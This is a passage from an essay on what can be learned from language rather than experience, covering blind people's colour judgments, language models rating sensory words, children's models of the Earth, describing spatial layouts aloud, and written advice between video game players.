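Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, looked for the reasoning behind such judgments. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Many colours help the first object in each pair serve its purpose, but are useless or distracting in the second.

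On average, a blind person's estimates correlated with those of the sighted reference group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. Separate volunteers had rated how useful it was for each object to have many colours, and these ratings predicted the estimates of blind and sighted people about equally well (0.82 and 0.84). But participants gave different reasons. One sighted person relied on memory, saying of fairy-tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind person considered what the maker wanted, saying that such books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

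But people can also learn from which words occur together, without any theory of why. The researchers tested a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, trained only on text, with the same questions. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Its explanation for instruction manuals referred to what "most I've seen" look like, although it had never seen one. Similar answers therefore don't prove that someone is reasoning about purposes. A model trained on far more text than any person has read can also rely more on memory. The case for inference is stronger in blind people because they remember colour facts poorly, yet make sensible predictions about unfamiliar objects. It is unknown how they build the underlying theory from conversation.

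Perhaps people born blind, like the man with the trumpet, understand colours by matching them to things they can hear or touch. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Brain scans suggest that language matters more than such matches. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, when people judge how similar two colours are, the similarity shows up in the visual cortex in sighted people but in language-related regions in blind people.

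### What language models recover from text

Blind people still hear trumpets, handle bananas and stroke dogs, so studying them cannot show what words alone can teach. Language models trained only on text provide a closer test. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. Six measured how much people experience it through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as a hand or foot.

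The researchers checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, reached that level on four of the seven general scales and none of the eleven for the senses and the body. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, reached it on all seven general scales, four of the six for the senses and two of the five for the body. The improvement was largest on the scales that people associate with vision. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

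These are old models, and newer ones do much better at rating. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a similar task. The best model's correlation with human ratings was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. But when asked for whatever properties came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", people mentioned feelings and inner states more often, while the models relied more on word associations. The researchers sorted the answers into types, and no model's pattern of types correlated with the human one above 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. The models had information that they didn't use unless asked, like the blind participants who could name the colour of a fruit but didn't sort by it.

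Further training can also bring a model's ratings closer to people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. Before the training, the model matched people poorly on which words were similar in sensation and movement, with a correlation of 0.19. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model had not just memorised a list. But training on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved the model's ratings.

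All these tests measure whether a model can report what people experience. Mary could have answered the same questionnaire perfectly without leaving her room, so a high score does not show that a model has what she gained from seeing the tomato.

### Choosing an experience that nobody can describe

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that Mary's problem affects some of the most important decisions people make. On the standard theory of rational choice, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Paul's main example is a couple deciding whether to have a first child. If the value of becoming a parent depends on what it is like, and they can learn that only by becoming parents, they have no value to put into the calculation. Parenthood may also change what they care about,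 so even an estimate that is accurate by their present standards might be wrong by their later ones. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. A diner who has never tried a dish can reasonably order it because friends with similar tastes enjoyed it. The couple can likewise ask parents and find out how parenthood affected people in similar circumstances.

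This seems right as far as it goes, since blind people also judge correctly which objects would look colourful to others. But Paul's couple want to know what parenthood would be like for them, and other people's reports are a less reliable guide to that. Parents differ more than diners do, and those who regret having children may be reluctant to say so.

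## Children who are told that the Earth is round

A young child who hears that the Earth is round usually has earlier beliefs that contradict it, unlike someone born blind who hears that polar bears are white. To the child, the ground looks flat, and things fall when nothing holds them up, so people on the underside of a ball ought to fall off. Psychologists use the term conceptual change for learning that requires people to revise what they already believe, not just add a new fact. Children's ideas about the shape of the Earth are a standard example, and they seem to support the view that knowledge has to grow through experience.

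### The models that children seemed to hold

In *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) studied 60 children aged six to eleven at a school in Urbana, Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades. An interviewer saw each child alone for 30 to 45 minutes, asked 48 questions about astronomy, and had the child make drawings.

Some questions were factual, such as "What is the shape of the earth?", and a child could answer them by repeating what an adult had said. Vosniadou (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy*, calls others generative, such as whether you would ever reach the edge of the Earth if you walked in a straight line for many days. Children have rarely heard the answer to such a question and have to work it out, so it serves as a small test of transfer. All but one of the first-graders called the Earth round or a circle, but 60 per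 cent of them also said that it had an edge. Three quarters thought that a ball dropped by a person standing at the bottom of the Earth would fall away from the Earth.

The researchers then looked for a picture of the Earth that would explain all of a child's answers. Dean reports in *How Children Learn the Earth Isn't Flat* that twenty-three children seemed to think of the Earth as a sphere with people living all around it. Twelve seemed to picture a hollow ball with people on flat ground inside. Eight seemed to believe in two Earths, a flat one that we stand on and a round one in the sky. Four described a ball flattened at the top and bottom, where people live. One described a flat disc and another a flat rectangle. The other eleven children's answers did not fit any single picture.

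Vosniadou and Brewer propose that children accept the sentence "the Earth is round" but keep two older beliefs, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. They then build a model in which everything they believe is true. Children who believe in two Earths give up neither older belief, because they have only added a round object to the sky. Children who believe in a hollow Earth accept that the Earth can hang in space with nothing under it, but still think that people need a flat floor. No adult had told them that we live inside the Earth, so Vosniadou concludes that they must have put the idea together themselves. Piaget would have called this assimilation. Children arrive at a sphere with people all around it only when they reinterpret both older beliefs.

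Vosniadou describes three levels of understanding. At the first, children can repeat what adults tell them but still use their old beliefs to answer new questions. Some thought that gravity would hold a person to the bottom of the Earth but not the ball in the person's hand. At the second level, they notice the contradiction and build a compromise, such as the hollow Earth. At the third, they can use the adult model to answer new questions. A child may reach different levels on different topics. All the fifth-graders said that the Earth moves, but only 70 per cent used its movement to explain why the sun disappears at night.

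Older students can also stay at the first level. *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1994) describes Sadler's interviews with 25 ninth-graders, more than half of whom were finishing a year-long Earth science course. The students taking the course explained day and night no better than the others, though they used words like "orbit" and "tilt" more often.

### Did the questions create the models?

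Other psychologists doubt that young children have any model of the Earth. They think children collect unconnected facts, which fit together only once they learn the scientific account. Siegal, Butterworth and Newcombe showed four- and five-year-olds plastic models and asked them to choose between two answers, whereas Vosniadou and Brewer had asked open questions. Children in Australia often answered correctly, and those who didn't tended to contradict themselves.

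Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, used the same approach with 167 London children aged four to eight. Each child chose between a ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc, then said whether you could fall off the edge of the world, whether people could live all over it, and whether the sky was all around it or only on top. If the children had models, their answers should go together. If they had only loose facts, a child who got one answer right would be no more likely to get another right, and the proportion with all four right would be the product of the four separate proportions:

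0.85 × 0.67 × 0.71 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21

In fact, 27 per cent of the children got all four right, close enough to 21 per cent that the difference could be due to chance. Only one child gave all the answers expected of someone who believes the Earth is flat, and no child picked both the ball and the disc to show two Earths.

Nobes and colleagues also criticised Vosniadou and Brewer for adjusting their definitions of the models after looking at the children's answers, and for allowing each child one answer that did not fit. In London, the six most common combinations of answers covered 77 per cent of the children, and children who knew only unconnected facts would have produced the same figure. In Urbana, a few patterns covered four fifths of the children, but this alone does not show that the children held the models.

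The wording of the questions was another problem. "The earth" can mean the planet or the ground, and the anthropologist Tim Ingold defends a girl called Darcy, who said that the Earth was round and the ground flat. She was using two words consistently for two things, though an interviewer could conclude that she believed in two Earths. Adults find the questions difficult too. *Adults' representations of the earth* (Nobes and Panagiotaki, 2007) reports that fewer than half of 350 adults given the drawing task drew a scientific picture, and 15 per cent drew one identical to the children's supposedly naive drawings. *Mental models or methodological artefacts?* (Nobes and Panagiotaki, 2009) reports that far fewer adults gave unscientific answers when the task was reworded.

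Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, put the original questions to 44 astronomers and astronomy students in Paris and Toulouse. They compared the answers with those of two groups of six- and seven-year-olds from an earlier study, one asked the original questions and the other asked clearer ones. For example, an interviewer asked the second group to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship window before asking what shape it was. The table gives the percentage of children in each group who chose each answer. For the astronomers, it gives the percentage of all their answers, because some gave more than one.

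| Answer | Children, original wording | Children, new wording | Astronomers, original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is round like a ball | 31 | 91 | 40 |
| A long straight walk ends where it began | 45 | 67 | 74 |
| A long straight walk ends at the edge | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| There is sky or space below the Earth | 48 | 76 | 34 |

Most of the astronomers' "wrong" answers were reasonable. About half their answers on shape described the Earth as a slightly flattened ball, which is more accurate, and many astronomers took "below the earth" to mean under the ground. Even when the researchers counted only each astronomer's most scientific answers, Vosniadou and Brewer's method credited a scientific model to just 18 of the 42 who had made drawings. Since the method underestimated most of these astronomers, it must also have underestimated the children.

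But the same results show that confusing questions do not explain all of the children's errors. The method classified the other 24 astronomers as inconsistent, and none as believing in a flat, hollow or double Earth. None of them thought that a walker would come to an edge, but a quarter of the children still did after the rewording. The drop from 40 per cent could be due to chance in groups of 42 and 85. The spaceship question may also be easier because a child who has seen a photograph of the Earth from space can answer it from memory, without knowing how people manage to live on the far side.

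Vosniadou's distinction between factual and generative questions suggests a similar reply to the London study. When children choose between two answers, they may recognise the correct one without being able to produce or use it. Baldy reports this objection to the forced-choice method, along with the objections to open questions. Children who guess will also give inconsistent answers, whatever they believe. Nobes and colleagues answer that guessing should have lowered the scores, but the London children scored higher than those in Urbana. This is only partly convincing, because guessing between two answers is right half the time, and the four- and five-year-olds did no better than that when asked whether people can live all over the world.

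Children's answers depend on the method used to test them. In *Children's representations of the earth*, Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee tested 59 six-year-olds with different methods. Questioning like Vosniadou's produced answers that looked like naive models, while other methods produced fragmentary answers. But when Vosniadou, Brewer and Samarapungavan let children in India choose or shape physical models instead of drawing, they still found hollow and flat Earths, though no double ones. The double Earth may well be a product of the drawings and the word "earth", but the hollow Earth is harder to explain this way. How many children believe in a hollow Earth is uncertain, though twelve in 60 is probably too high.

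Both sides' results show that children can state the shape of the Earth long before they can use the idea. In London, 98 per cent of the eight-year-olds chose the ball, but 30 per cent said you could fall off the edge of the world and about a third put the sky only on top. Those children may have had a compromise model or just known an isolated fact. Either way, they had heard and accepted the sentence without drawing the conclusions an adult would draw from it.

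### Getting worse while learning

Vosniadou and Brewer also asked the Urbana children whether the moon moves. Fifteen of the 20 first-graders said yes, but only nine of the third-graders and eleven of the fifth-graders did. Undergraduates in the researchers' unpublished data also said yes. Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped because a graph of correct answers against age falls and then rises.

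The reasons behind the answers explain the dip. First-graders who say the moon moves tend to mean it goes up when the sun goes down. Many of the older children have learned the Earth turns and imagine the sun and the moon fixed on opposite sides of it, so that night comes when our side turns towards the moon. One fifth-grader said the moon moves, then told the interviewer to cross that out, because "It's you that's moving." He was wrong about the moon, but he was using a turning Earth to think about the sky, which few first-graders could do. Adults say the moon moves because they know it goes around the Earth.

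Answers about the sun show an even deeper dip if we compare two of the studies. In Urbana, 65 per cent of the first-graders and 30 per cent of the fifth-graders said that the sun moves. So did 36 of the 44 astronomers in France, some of whom explained that it moves relative to other stars or within the galaxy. If "the sun moves" were marked correct, most of the fifth-graders would fail a question that most of the first-graders and astronomers would pass.

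The best-known example of U-shaped learning is the English past tense. A child of two or three may correctly say "went", having learned it as a separate word. Later the same child starts to say "goed", which adults don't say, and later still returns to "went". By the time children say "goed", they have heard many verbs like "walked", "played" and "jumped" and have worked out, without being told, that adding "-ed" puts a verb in the past. The rule is right for most verbs and lets children form the past tense of verbs they have never heard before. But they also apply it to "go", because they have not yet learned firmly enough that "went" takes its place. With more practice, "went" comes to mind quickly enough to prevent the mistake. The stages overlap, and most children still say "went" some of the time throughout. Even so, children's scores would fall on a test of irregular verbs alone while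 rising on a test of invented verbs.

People who call learning non-linear can mean two fairly precise things. One is that performance can fall while knowledge improves, as it does with "goed" and with the moon. This happens when a learner replaces a lucky or separately memorised answer with a general idea that still lacks its exceptions and details.

Children also learn different things from the same sentence at different stages. If Vosniadou and Brewer are right, a child told that "the Earth is round" may at first imagine a second Earth in the sky, later imagine a hollow ball that people live inside, and eventually conclude that a traveller who keeps going will come home. Likewise, a child who thinks of the Earth as flat ground resting on more ground can hardly use the fact that it turns to explain night. Teachers may therefore have to repeat a true sentence years later, even to a child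 who could recite it the first time.

The evidence for these sequences is weaker for the Earth than for the past tense, where researchers have recorded individual children's speech over months and years. Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed each age group once and inferred the path from differences between younger and older children. They did not observe any child moving from two Earths to a hollow one and then to a sphere.

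### Where the correct model comes from

Children learn the correct model of the Earth mostly from parents, teachers, books and pictures. They don't work it out from experience, because they can't see that the Earth is round or feel that it turns, and their daily experience suggests the opposite. In London, children with larger vocabularies were more likely to choose the ball and to say that nobody could fall off. Nobes and colleagues concluded that children probably acquire this knowledge mainly through language. Siegal, Butterworth and Newcombe found that Australian children understood the Earth's shape earlier than English children, although the two groups were equally good at spatial reasoning. They suggested that Australian children may hear more about people on the other side of the world.

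Telling children competing explanations can also delay their acceptance of the scientific account of the Earth and sun. Nobes and colleagues describe children in Burkina Faso who hear the scientific account at school, while their elders and storytellers teach them that the Earth is flat and that the sun never appears at night because he quarrelled with the moon.

Vosniadou thinks teachers should find out what pupils already believe and help them restructure it. Nobes and colleagues think children have few strong beliefs to overcome, and that teachers mainly need to explain the facts in a way that makes sense to them. The interviews do not show which approach works better, because the researchers did not teach the children anything and so could not compare a plain explanation with one that starts from flat ground and falling objects. Both approaches still rely on a teacher telling children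 that the Earth is round.

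## Describing a flat aloud and the costs of putting experience into words

A teacher can say in one sentence that the Earth is round, even if children need years to work out what follows from it. Much of what people learn from experience is harder to put into a sentence. Someone who has lived in a flat for a year knows how all its rooms connect and can walk between any two of them in the dark. Explaining the layout to a friend on the telephone requires linearisation, which means turning knowledge with many connections into one sequence of words.

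In *Spatial networks as a site for the study of language and thought*, Linde and Labov (1975) asked New Yorkers to describe the layout of their apartments. The great majority took the listener on an imaginary tour. Emmorey and Falgier quote one tenant who describes opening the door into a tiny room, going through it to the foyer, and walking on to a living room on the left and a dining room on the right. Architects may do the same. In a pilot experiment for *The architect's perspective on the tour and map perspective*, 22 graduate students of architecture described their apartments, and most of them gave a tour.

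### Levelt's networks of dots

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt studied how speakers decide the order in which to say things, which he called the linearisation problem. This is easy for someone reporting an accident, who can follow the order of events, but the rooms of a flat have no such order. In *Linearization in Describing Spatial Networks*, Levelt (1982) replaced the rooms with coloured dots and the doorways with lines between them. He drew 53 networks and had 53 people describe each one into a tape recorder, from a marked starting point, so that a listener could draw it.

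When the dots formed a simple chain, every speaker followed it from one end to the other. At a branch, speakers had to describe one arm and come back later for the other. Thirty-three always jumped straight back to the branching point. After going right from a red dot to a yellow one and a green one, they said that from red you could also go left. Sixteen always retraced their steps, from green to yellow to red, before setting off again, and four people did both. When one branch led to another, speakers finished the most recent one before returning to an earlier one, and only three of the 33 jumpers ever broke this rule.

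Levelt's *The speaker's linearization problem* (1981) explains such habits by the limits of working memory, the small store for what people are using at the moment. A speaker who jumps has to remember where to jump back to, and tries to keep these "return addresses" few. This would also explain why jumpers usually described short branches before long ones, and simple branches before complicated ones. People who retraced their steps had no addresses to remember. They too started with short branches, but they tended to choose the more complicated branch first, which Levelt had not predicted.

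### A flat with six rooms and eight doorways

A flat might have a hall with doors to the living room, bedroom, kitchen and bathroom. The living room also has doors to the bedroom and dining room. Another door connects the dining room to the kitchen, and another connects the bedroom to the bathroom. The flat has six rooms and eight doorways, not counting the front door.

A tenant might say that the front door opens into the hall, and that a door from the hall leads to the living room. The dining room and bedroom are both off the living room, and the kitchen and bathroom are off the hall. This description is true and includes every room, but it mentions only one doorway for each of the five rooms beyond the hall, so it leaves out three of the flat's eight interior doorways. The listener doesn't know that the bedroom also opens into the hall and the bathroom, or that the kitchen opens into the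 dining room. They may think that a guest sleeping in the bedroom has to cross the living room to reach the bathroom, and that the cook has to carry every dish through the hall to get to the dining room.

Another tour might leave out different doorways, but it would still leave out three unless the speaker mentioned them separately. A tour of *n* rooms needs only *n* − 1 doorways, however many there are, so the more connections a subject has, the more this kind of explanation omits. Six ideas that are all related to one another have 15 relations between them (6 × 5 / 2), and introducing each new idea through one earlier idea leaves out ten. With 20 such ideas, it leaves out 171 of 190. Few subjects are so tightly connected, and many relations are not worth mentioning. But if depth lies in the connections between ideas, as one of Yudkowsky's readers argued, a listener can hear about every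 idea in a subject and still miss what makes an expert's knowledge deep.

The listener also has to remember which places the tour will return to. The table lists these places as the speaker reaches each room, for the tour above and for one that starts with the kitchen.

| Living room first | Places to remember | Kitchen first | Places to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | none | Hall | none |
| Living room | hall | Kitchen | hall |
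| Dining room | hall, living room | Bathroom | hall |
| Bedroom | hall | Living room | none |
| Kitchen | hall | Dining room | living room |
| Bathroom | none | Bedroom | none |

Both tours use the same five doorways, but a listener who hears about the kitchen first never has to remember more than one place at a time. Levelt thought the peak memory load mattered more than the average, because people can remember a little for a long time but fail when they briefly have to remember too much. If the speaker retraces every step, the listener doesn't have to remember even that one place, but the description can be 50 per cent longer. In either case, a listener without pencil and paper also has to remember the plan itself.

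Each of the three missing doorways would complete a loop, such as the walk from the hall through the living room, dining room and kitchen back to the hall. Levelt's speakers found loops the hardest part of the task. If they noticed a loop in time, they could follow it back to the branch without having to remember the branch. Often they described the loop as two separate branches instead. The speakers who retraced their steps left a third of their loop descriptions incomplete, and the jumpers left 8 per cent of theirs incomplete.

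The order speakers follow can also make them forget things they know well. Levelt's colleague Veronika Ullmer-Ehrich asked people to describe their living rooms and found that they usually imagined standing in the doorway and looking along the walls. Several forgot the furniture in the middle. Word order may also add a meaning the speaker has to watch for, since "she married and became pregnant" and "she became pregnant and married" suggest different stories. As Levelt (1993) points out, an image of a room does not determine whether to say that the table is in front of the window or that the window is behind the table.

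Levelt found that speakers had no workable order for explaining chess to beginners. Their explanations were chaotic, and he concluded that the game could apparently be taught only while playing it. Layouts are much easier to describe, and Taylor and Tversky, in *Perspective in spatial descriptions*, write that language alone can convey them "remarkably well". A flat has only a few doorways, and every listener already knows what a doorway is, whereas a beginner at chess has to learn what the pieces do, and the use of each piece depends on where all the others stand.

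### How much a speaker can say in an hour

Speech is slow, and people cannot speed it up much by choosing another language. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts in 17 languages. To estimate the information rate, they multiplied syllables per second, excluding pauses, by the average information in each syllable. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely syllables, and two bits between four (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, 2019). A Basque syllable carries about 5 bits and a Vietnamese one about 8, but people talk faster in languages with less information per syllable. The average rate was about 39 bits per second. Rates still varied, with a standard deviation of 13 per cent of the average, compared with 17 per cent for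 syllables per second.

At this rate, an hour of talk without pauses contains 39 × 3,600 ≈ 140,000 bits, or less than 18 kilobytes. Matuschak, in *In what senses are lectures effective?*, similarly thinks lecture courses lack the bandwidth to convey what is in their textbooks. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the senses gather about a billion bits per second but that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second, so people use very little of what they see and hear. A learner who spends an hour in a workshop instead of a lecture hall therefore takes in vastly more data but does not necessarily learn more.

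These bits also don't measure meaning. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word, so reading nonsense made of the same syllables would score as highly as reading a physics lecture. Counting verbs gives a rougher but more useful estimate of how fast people can make statements. In a lecture, Levelt counted seven full verbs in 27 seconds of one woman's account, or about one every four seconds, and attributed this pace to the time it takes to plan and order what to say. If each statement takes four seconds, the tenant could add the three missing doorways in 12 seconds, and an expert could state the 171 missing relations in about 11 minutes. So the speed of speech explains only a small part of what speakers leave out. The speaker also has to notice that a connection is missing and worth stating, and the listener has to use it.

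### What speakers think they have got across

A listener has to rebuild what the speaker knows from the words and from what the listener already knows. Speakers tend to overestimate how well this works. Adam Mastroianni's *You can't reach the brain through the ears* describes the best-known evidence, a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton. People tapped out songs such as "Yankee Doodle", and a partner tried to name each tune. The tappers, who could hear the melody and words in their heads, expected their partners to recognise half the songs from the taps alone, but the partners recognised 2.5 per cent.

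Newton's study appeared only in her dissertation. Tapping also removes the melody, so we can learn little about ordinary speech from the large gap she found. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau, Geipel and colleagues tested speech with 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers, who also sat back to back. One person said a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" and tried to convey one of four meanings, for instance anger at someone half an hour late or suspicion of an affair. Listeners picked the right meaning 44 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Speakers thought they had succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85 per cent of the time. Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings and were right 35 per cent of the time, but believed they were right 65 per cent of the time.

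The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous phrases and did not let listeners ask questions. They think the results apply directly to lectures and letters, and less certainly to conversation. Still, they cite a study of hospital handovers in which the doctors did talk to each other. For 60 per cent of the patients, the incoming doctor did not recognise what the departing doctor considered the most important information, though both thought the handover had gone well.

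Knowing the tune may not fully explain the tapper's overconfidence. In Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), people read ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one meaning. They believed they had succeeded 72 per cent of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that they were misunderstood 39 per cent of the time, so they had actually succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Other people, who were told the intended meaning, listened to recordings and estimated that the speakers had succeeded 56 per cent of the time. These listeners knew the meaning too but did not overestimate, so trying to convey a meaning seems to make people overconfident in a way that merely knowing it does not.

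Listeners' overconfidence is the more serious problem for teaching, because listeners who think they have understood have no reason to ask questions. Their overconfidence also seems to grow with familiarity. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect. Familiar technical words may have a similar effect on students, though the experiment did not test this.

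### Text with links

A floor plan avoids most of the problems of the spoken tour because it shows all eight doorways at once. Hypertext is an attempt to do something similar with words. The writer divides a text into passages and links them, so a reader can go directly from the passage about the kitchen to the one about the dining room.

But people can still read only one passage at a time. Links leave the order to a reader who doesn't know the subject rather than a writer who does. A reader who follows one link also has to remember the others they meant to try, much like a listener waiting for the tour to return to the hall. Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre reviewed the experiments in *Cognitive load in hypertext reading* (2007), where cognitive load means the demands a task makes on working memory. They found that having to decide which links to follow tended to impair reading. People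 with little working memory and little knowledge of the subject usually did worse with hypertext, although beginners sometimes benefited when the links formed a hierarchy that matched the structure of the subject. Complicated overview diagrams did not reliably help. Hypertext therefore suits readers who already know roughly what they are looking for, while beginners usually need someone to choose the order for them.

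### Stories as simulated experience

A story is easier to put in order than a layout because its events already follow one another. A spoken tour of a flat is a story about walking through it. Stories can also serve as simulated experience, letting people imagine going through what someone else went through. Unlike a training simulator, a story doesn't let them act and see the result.

Mastroianni doubts that any wording can do much. While living at Harvard, he advised students applying for fellowships to study at Oxford, where he had been unhappy. He told them that the professors were uninterested, the classes were bad and the place was isolating. They thanked him and asked how many recommendation letters they needed. When he met some of them after they returned, they usually described Oxford in much the same words.

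Mastroianni thinks that most of an experience is lost when people summarise it, much as "lossy" compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail. He also gives three reasons why telling fails even when no detail is lost. People distrust talk because it takes little effort, and they assume that their own case is different. They also guard their most important beliefs, because they would be in constant danger if a stranger could overturn their view of themselves in a few sentences. Even a vivid and complete account of Oxford would meet these obstacles. He concludes that people can pass on wisdom only very slowly, perhaps over years. When his grandmother said "Be good" as a goodbye, the words meant a great deal to him because he had spent his childhood with her.

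His Oxford students are weak evidence, however, because they may have understood him and gone anyway for the prestige, which he admits was his own reason for going. If so, they learned from him what Oxford was like, even though it didn't change their decision.

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on reasoning, is more hopeful. In *Subskills of “Listening to Wisdom”*, he describes a graduate student who hears that they will burn out unless they pace themselves. The student takes this to mean that they might be tired for a week, works too hard and burns out. Arnold thinks the warning mainly fails to convey the size of the problem. The student agrees with it but changes their plans far less than the speaker intended.

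According to Arnold, a good story can restore some of this. The speaker has to find particular moments when the lesson mattered and say what they would have done without it. The speaker also has to know how listeners might wrongly think they have understood, and check for it. The listener needs similar experiences to draw on, like the coaches at Schwartz and Bransford's clinic, and the patience not to say "I get it" too soon.

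Arnold also argues that a story can sometimes teach more than the event. George Orwell's *1984* can explain clearly how a dictatorship works, while people living under one may be confused by propaganda, though the novel's readers probably get a shallower sense of dictatorship than those people do. A writer can leave out what doesn't matter and put a cause next to an effect that in life came years later. People also don't always notice what their experiences could teach them. Arnold suspects that many chess players climb the rankings without thinking about how many thousands of people they have overtaken.

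Arnold tried out his method when George Wang, a workshop participant, told him that working seriously at a competitive game would teach him something important about practice. Arnold guessed that this would take 40 to 120 hours of chess, and asked Wang to try to tell him the lesson instead. Arnold came away from their two-hour conversation with the idea that a hundred hours of effort moves a player only a short way along the range of human ability. He also learned that a player with a completely reliable teacher can correct a mistake at once, without wondering whether it was one. But they didn't discuss what he would do differently as a result, and he describes the transfer as partial. Nobody compared him with people who had done the practice, so the conversation shows at most that he could state the lessons.

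Stories can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Reading Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* left Arnold with a vague belief that learning to think rationally would give people superpowers, even though the book includes a warning that hard problems can take decades. Another series of novels later gave him a more modest view. He also warns that some cults tell so many moving stories that recruits cannot judge one before hearing the next. A false story about how to live may go unchallenged for years, whereas someone given a false description of a flat will discover the error on their first visit.

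### The price of the experience

Whether an experience is worth putting into words depends on how much time or harm the experience itself would involve. A visitor can walk through the flat in a minute and find all eight doorways, so a description is useful mainly to people who are somewhere else. Chess would have taken Arnold at least 40 hours. His graduate student may do lasting damage by burning out, and a country that learns about dictatorship by becoming one may be unable to go back.

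Even advice that usually fails can be worth giving when learning the same thing from experience takes a long time. If only one student in twenty listens to Mastroianni and avoids a wasted year, each conversation over lunch saves an average of 365 / 20 ≈ 18 days. This assumes he is right about Oxford, because a student who would have been happy there loses something by listening.

Experience can also teach people the wrong lesson, or lead them to take a correct one too far. After Arnold forgot to lock the front door a few times, one housemate reminded him of burglaries nearby, and a friend told him how frightening a break-in had been. He thinks he should have taken them more seriously. But he has also known people whose fear of crime led them to take far more precautions than seemed worthwhile, and as a listener he finds it hard to tell whether a warning reflects the real risk or excessive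 fear. Burglary victims know what a burglary is like, but they need figures from other people to know how likely another one is.

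## Written advice between video game players

People can learn a small video game in minutes, so researchers can compare players who get advice with players who have only their own practice, and count the lives each group loses. In *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), 120 adults each played five games from a set of ten. Each game is a grid of coloured squares. The player moves a dark blue square with the arrow keys, and nobody explains what the other colours do. Touching yellow might win the level, kill the player or do nothing. Each game has four levels with different layouts, and players must win each level to reach the next. The instructions allowed 15 lives per game, but the published results cover a budget of ten.

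Forty people played without help. After each game they wrote a message for someone who had never played it, and they earned a bonus if the reader did well. Another forty people read one of these messages before each game. The remaining forty read messages written by a computer program that had learned the games by playing them. The experiment tested whether readers could apply a message to new layouts, which is a modest kind of transfer. It did not test memory, because readers could look at the message throughout the game.

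A message from another person cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. When the program read the same messages, its median fell from 2.5 to 1.25. Advice helped most with rules that are hard to discover and dangers that are easy to describe. In *relational*, where players have to make new kinds of object by pushing others together, those who had read about this found the essential combinations 43 to 83 per cent faster. In *jaws* and three other games, players who had read a warning died 37 to 67 per cent less often.

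People gained least in games of aiming and quick reactions, such as *aliens* and *missileCommand*. A message can tell players to dodge the red squares but can't make them faster at dodging. (Colas and colleagues list *portals*, a game with teleporters and several deadly colours, among the games that gained most in one passage and among those that gained little in another.)

A player with good reactions mostly needs to learn the rules. When the program started with the complete and correct rules, it solved most of the games on its first life. Human messages conveyed less. Most described how something in the game worked, but only 64 per cent described how to win, and 11 per cent contained an error. One player of *relational* told the reader to push the blue squares into the orange ones, when blue had to touch yellow.

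The program's own messages were more thorough, and it learned more from them than from human messages. People learned about equally well from both. Some human advice relied on experience that the program lacked. For example, "Orange is like terminator" suggests to anyone who has seen the film that orange will hunt them down, but the program could make little use of it.

Colas and colleagues also let a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, play by itself. It never solved more than one level of any game, and advice did not reliably help it. Newer models do much better. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on similar games, giving them general hints but no messages from earlier players. Most of the models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. The best model solved 65 per cent of the levels, and people solved 75 per cent.

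### Combining advice with experience

The program treats a message as evidence about the rules, in the same way as it treats a collision that kills it. It combines the two with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game, a complete guess at how each colour moves, what happens when two colours touch, and how the player wins or loses. E is everything the program has experienced so far, and L is the message. The left-hand side is the probability that the theory is right, given E and L. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the product on the right for each theory it is considering, then scales the results to add up to 1.

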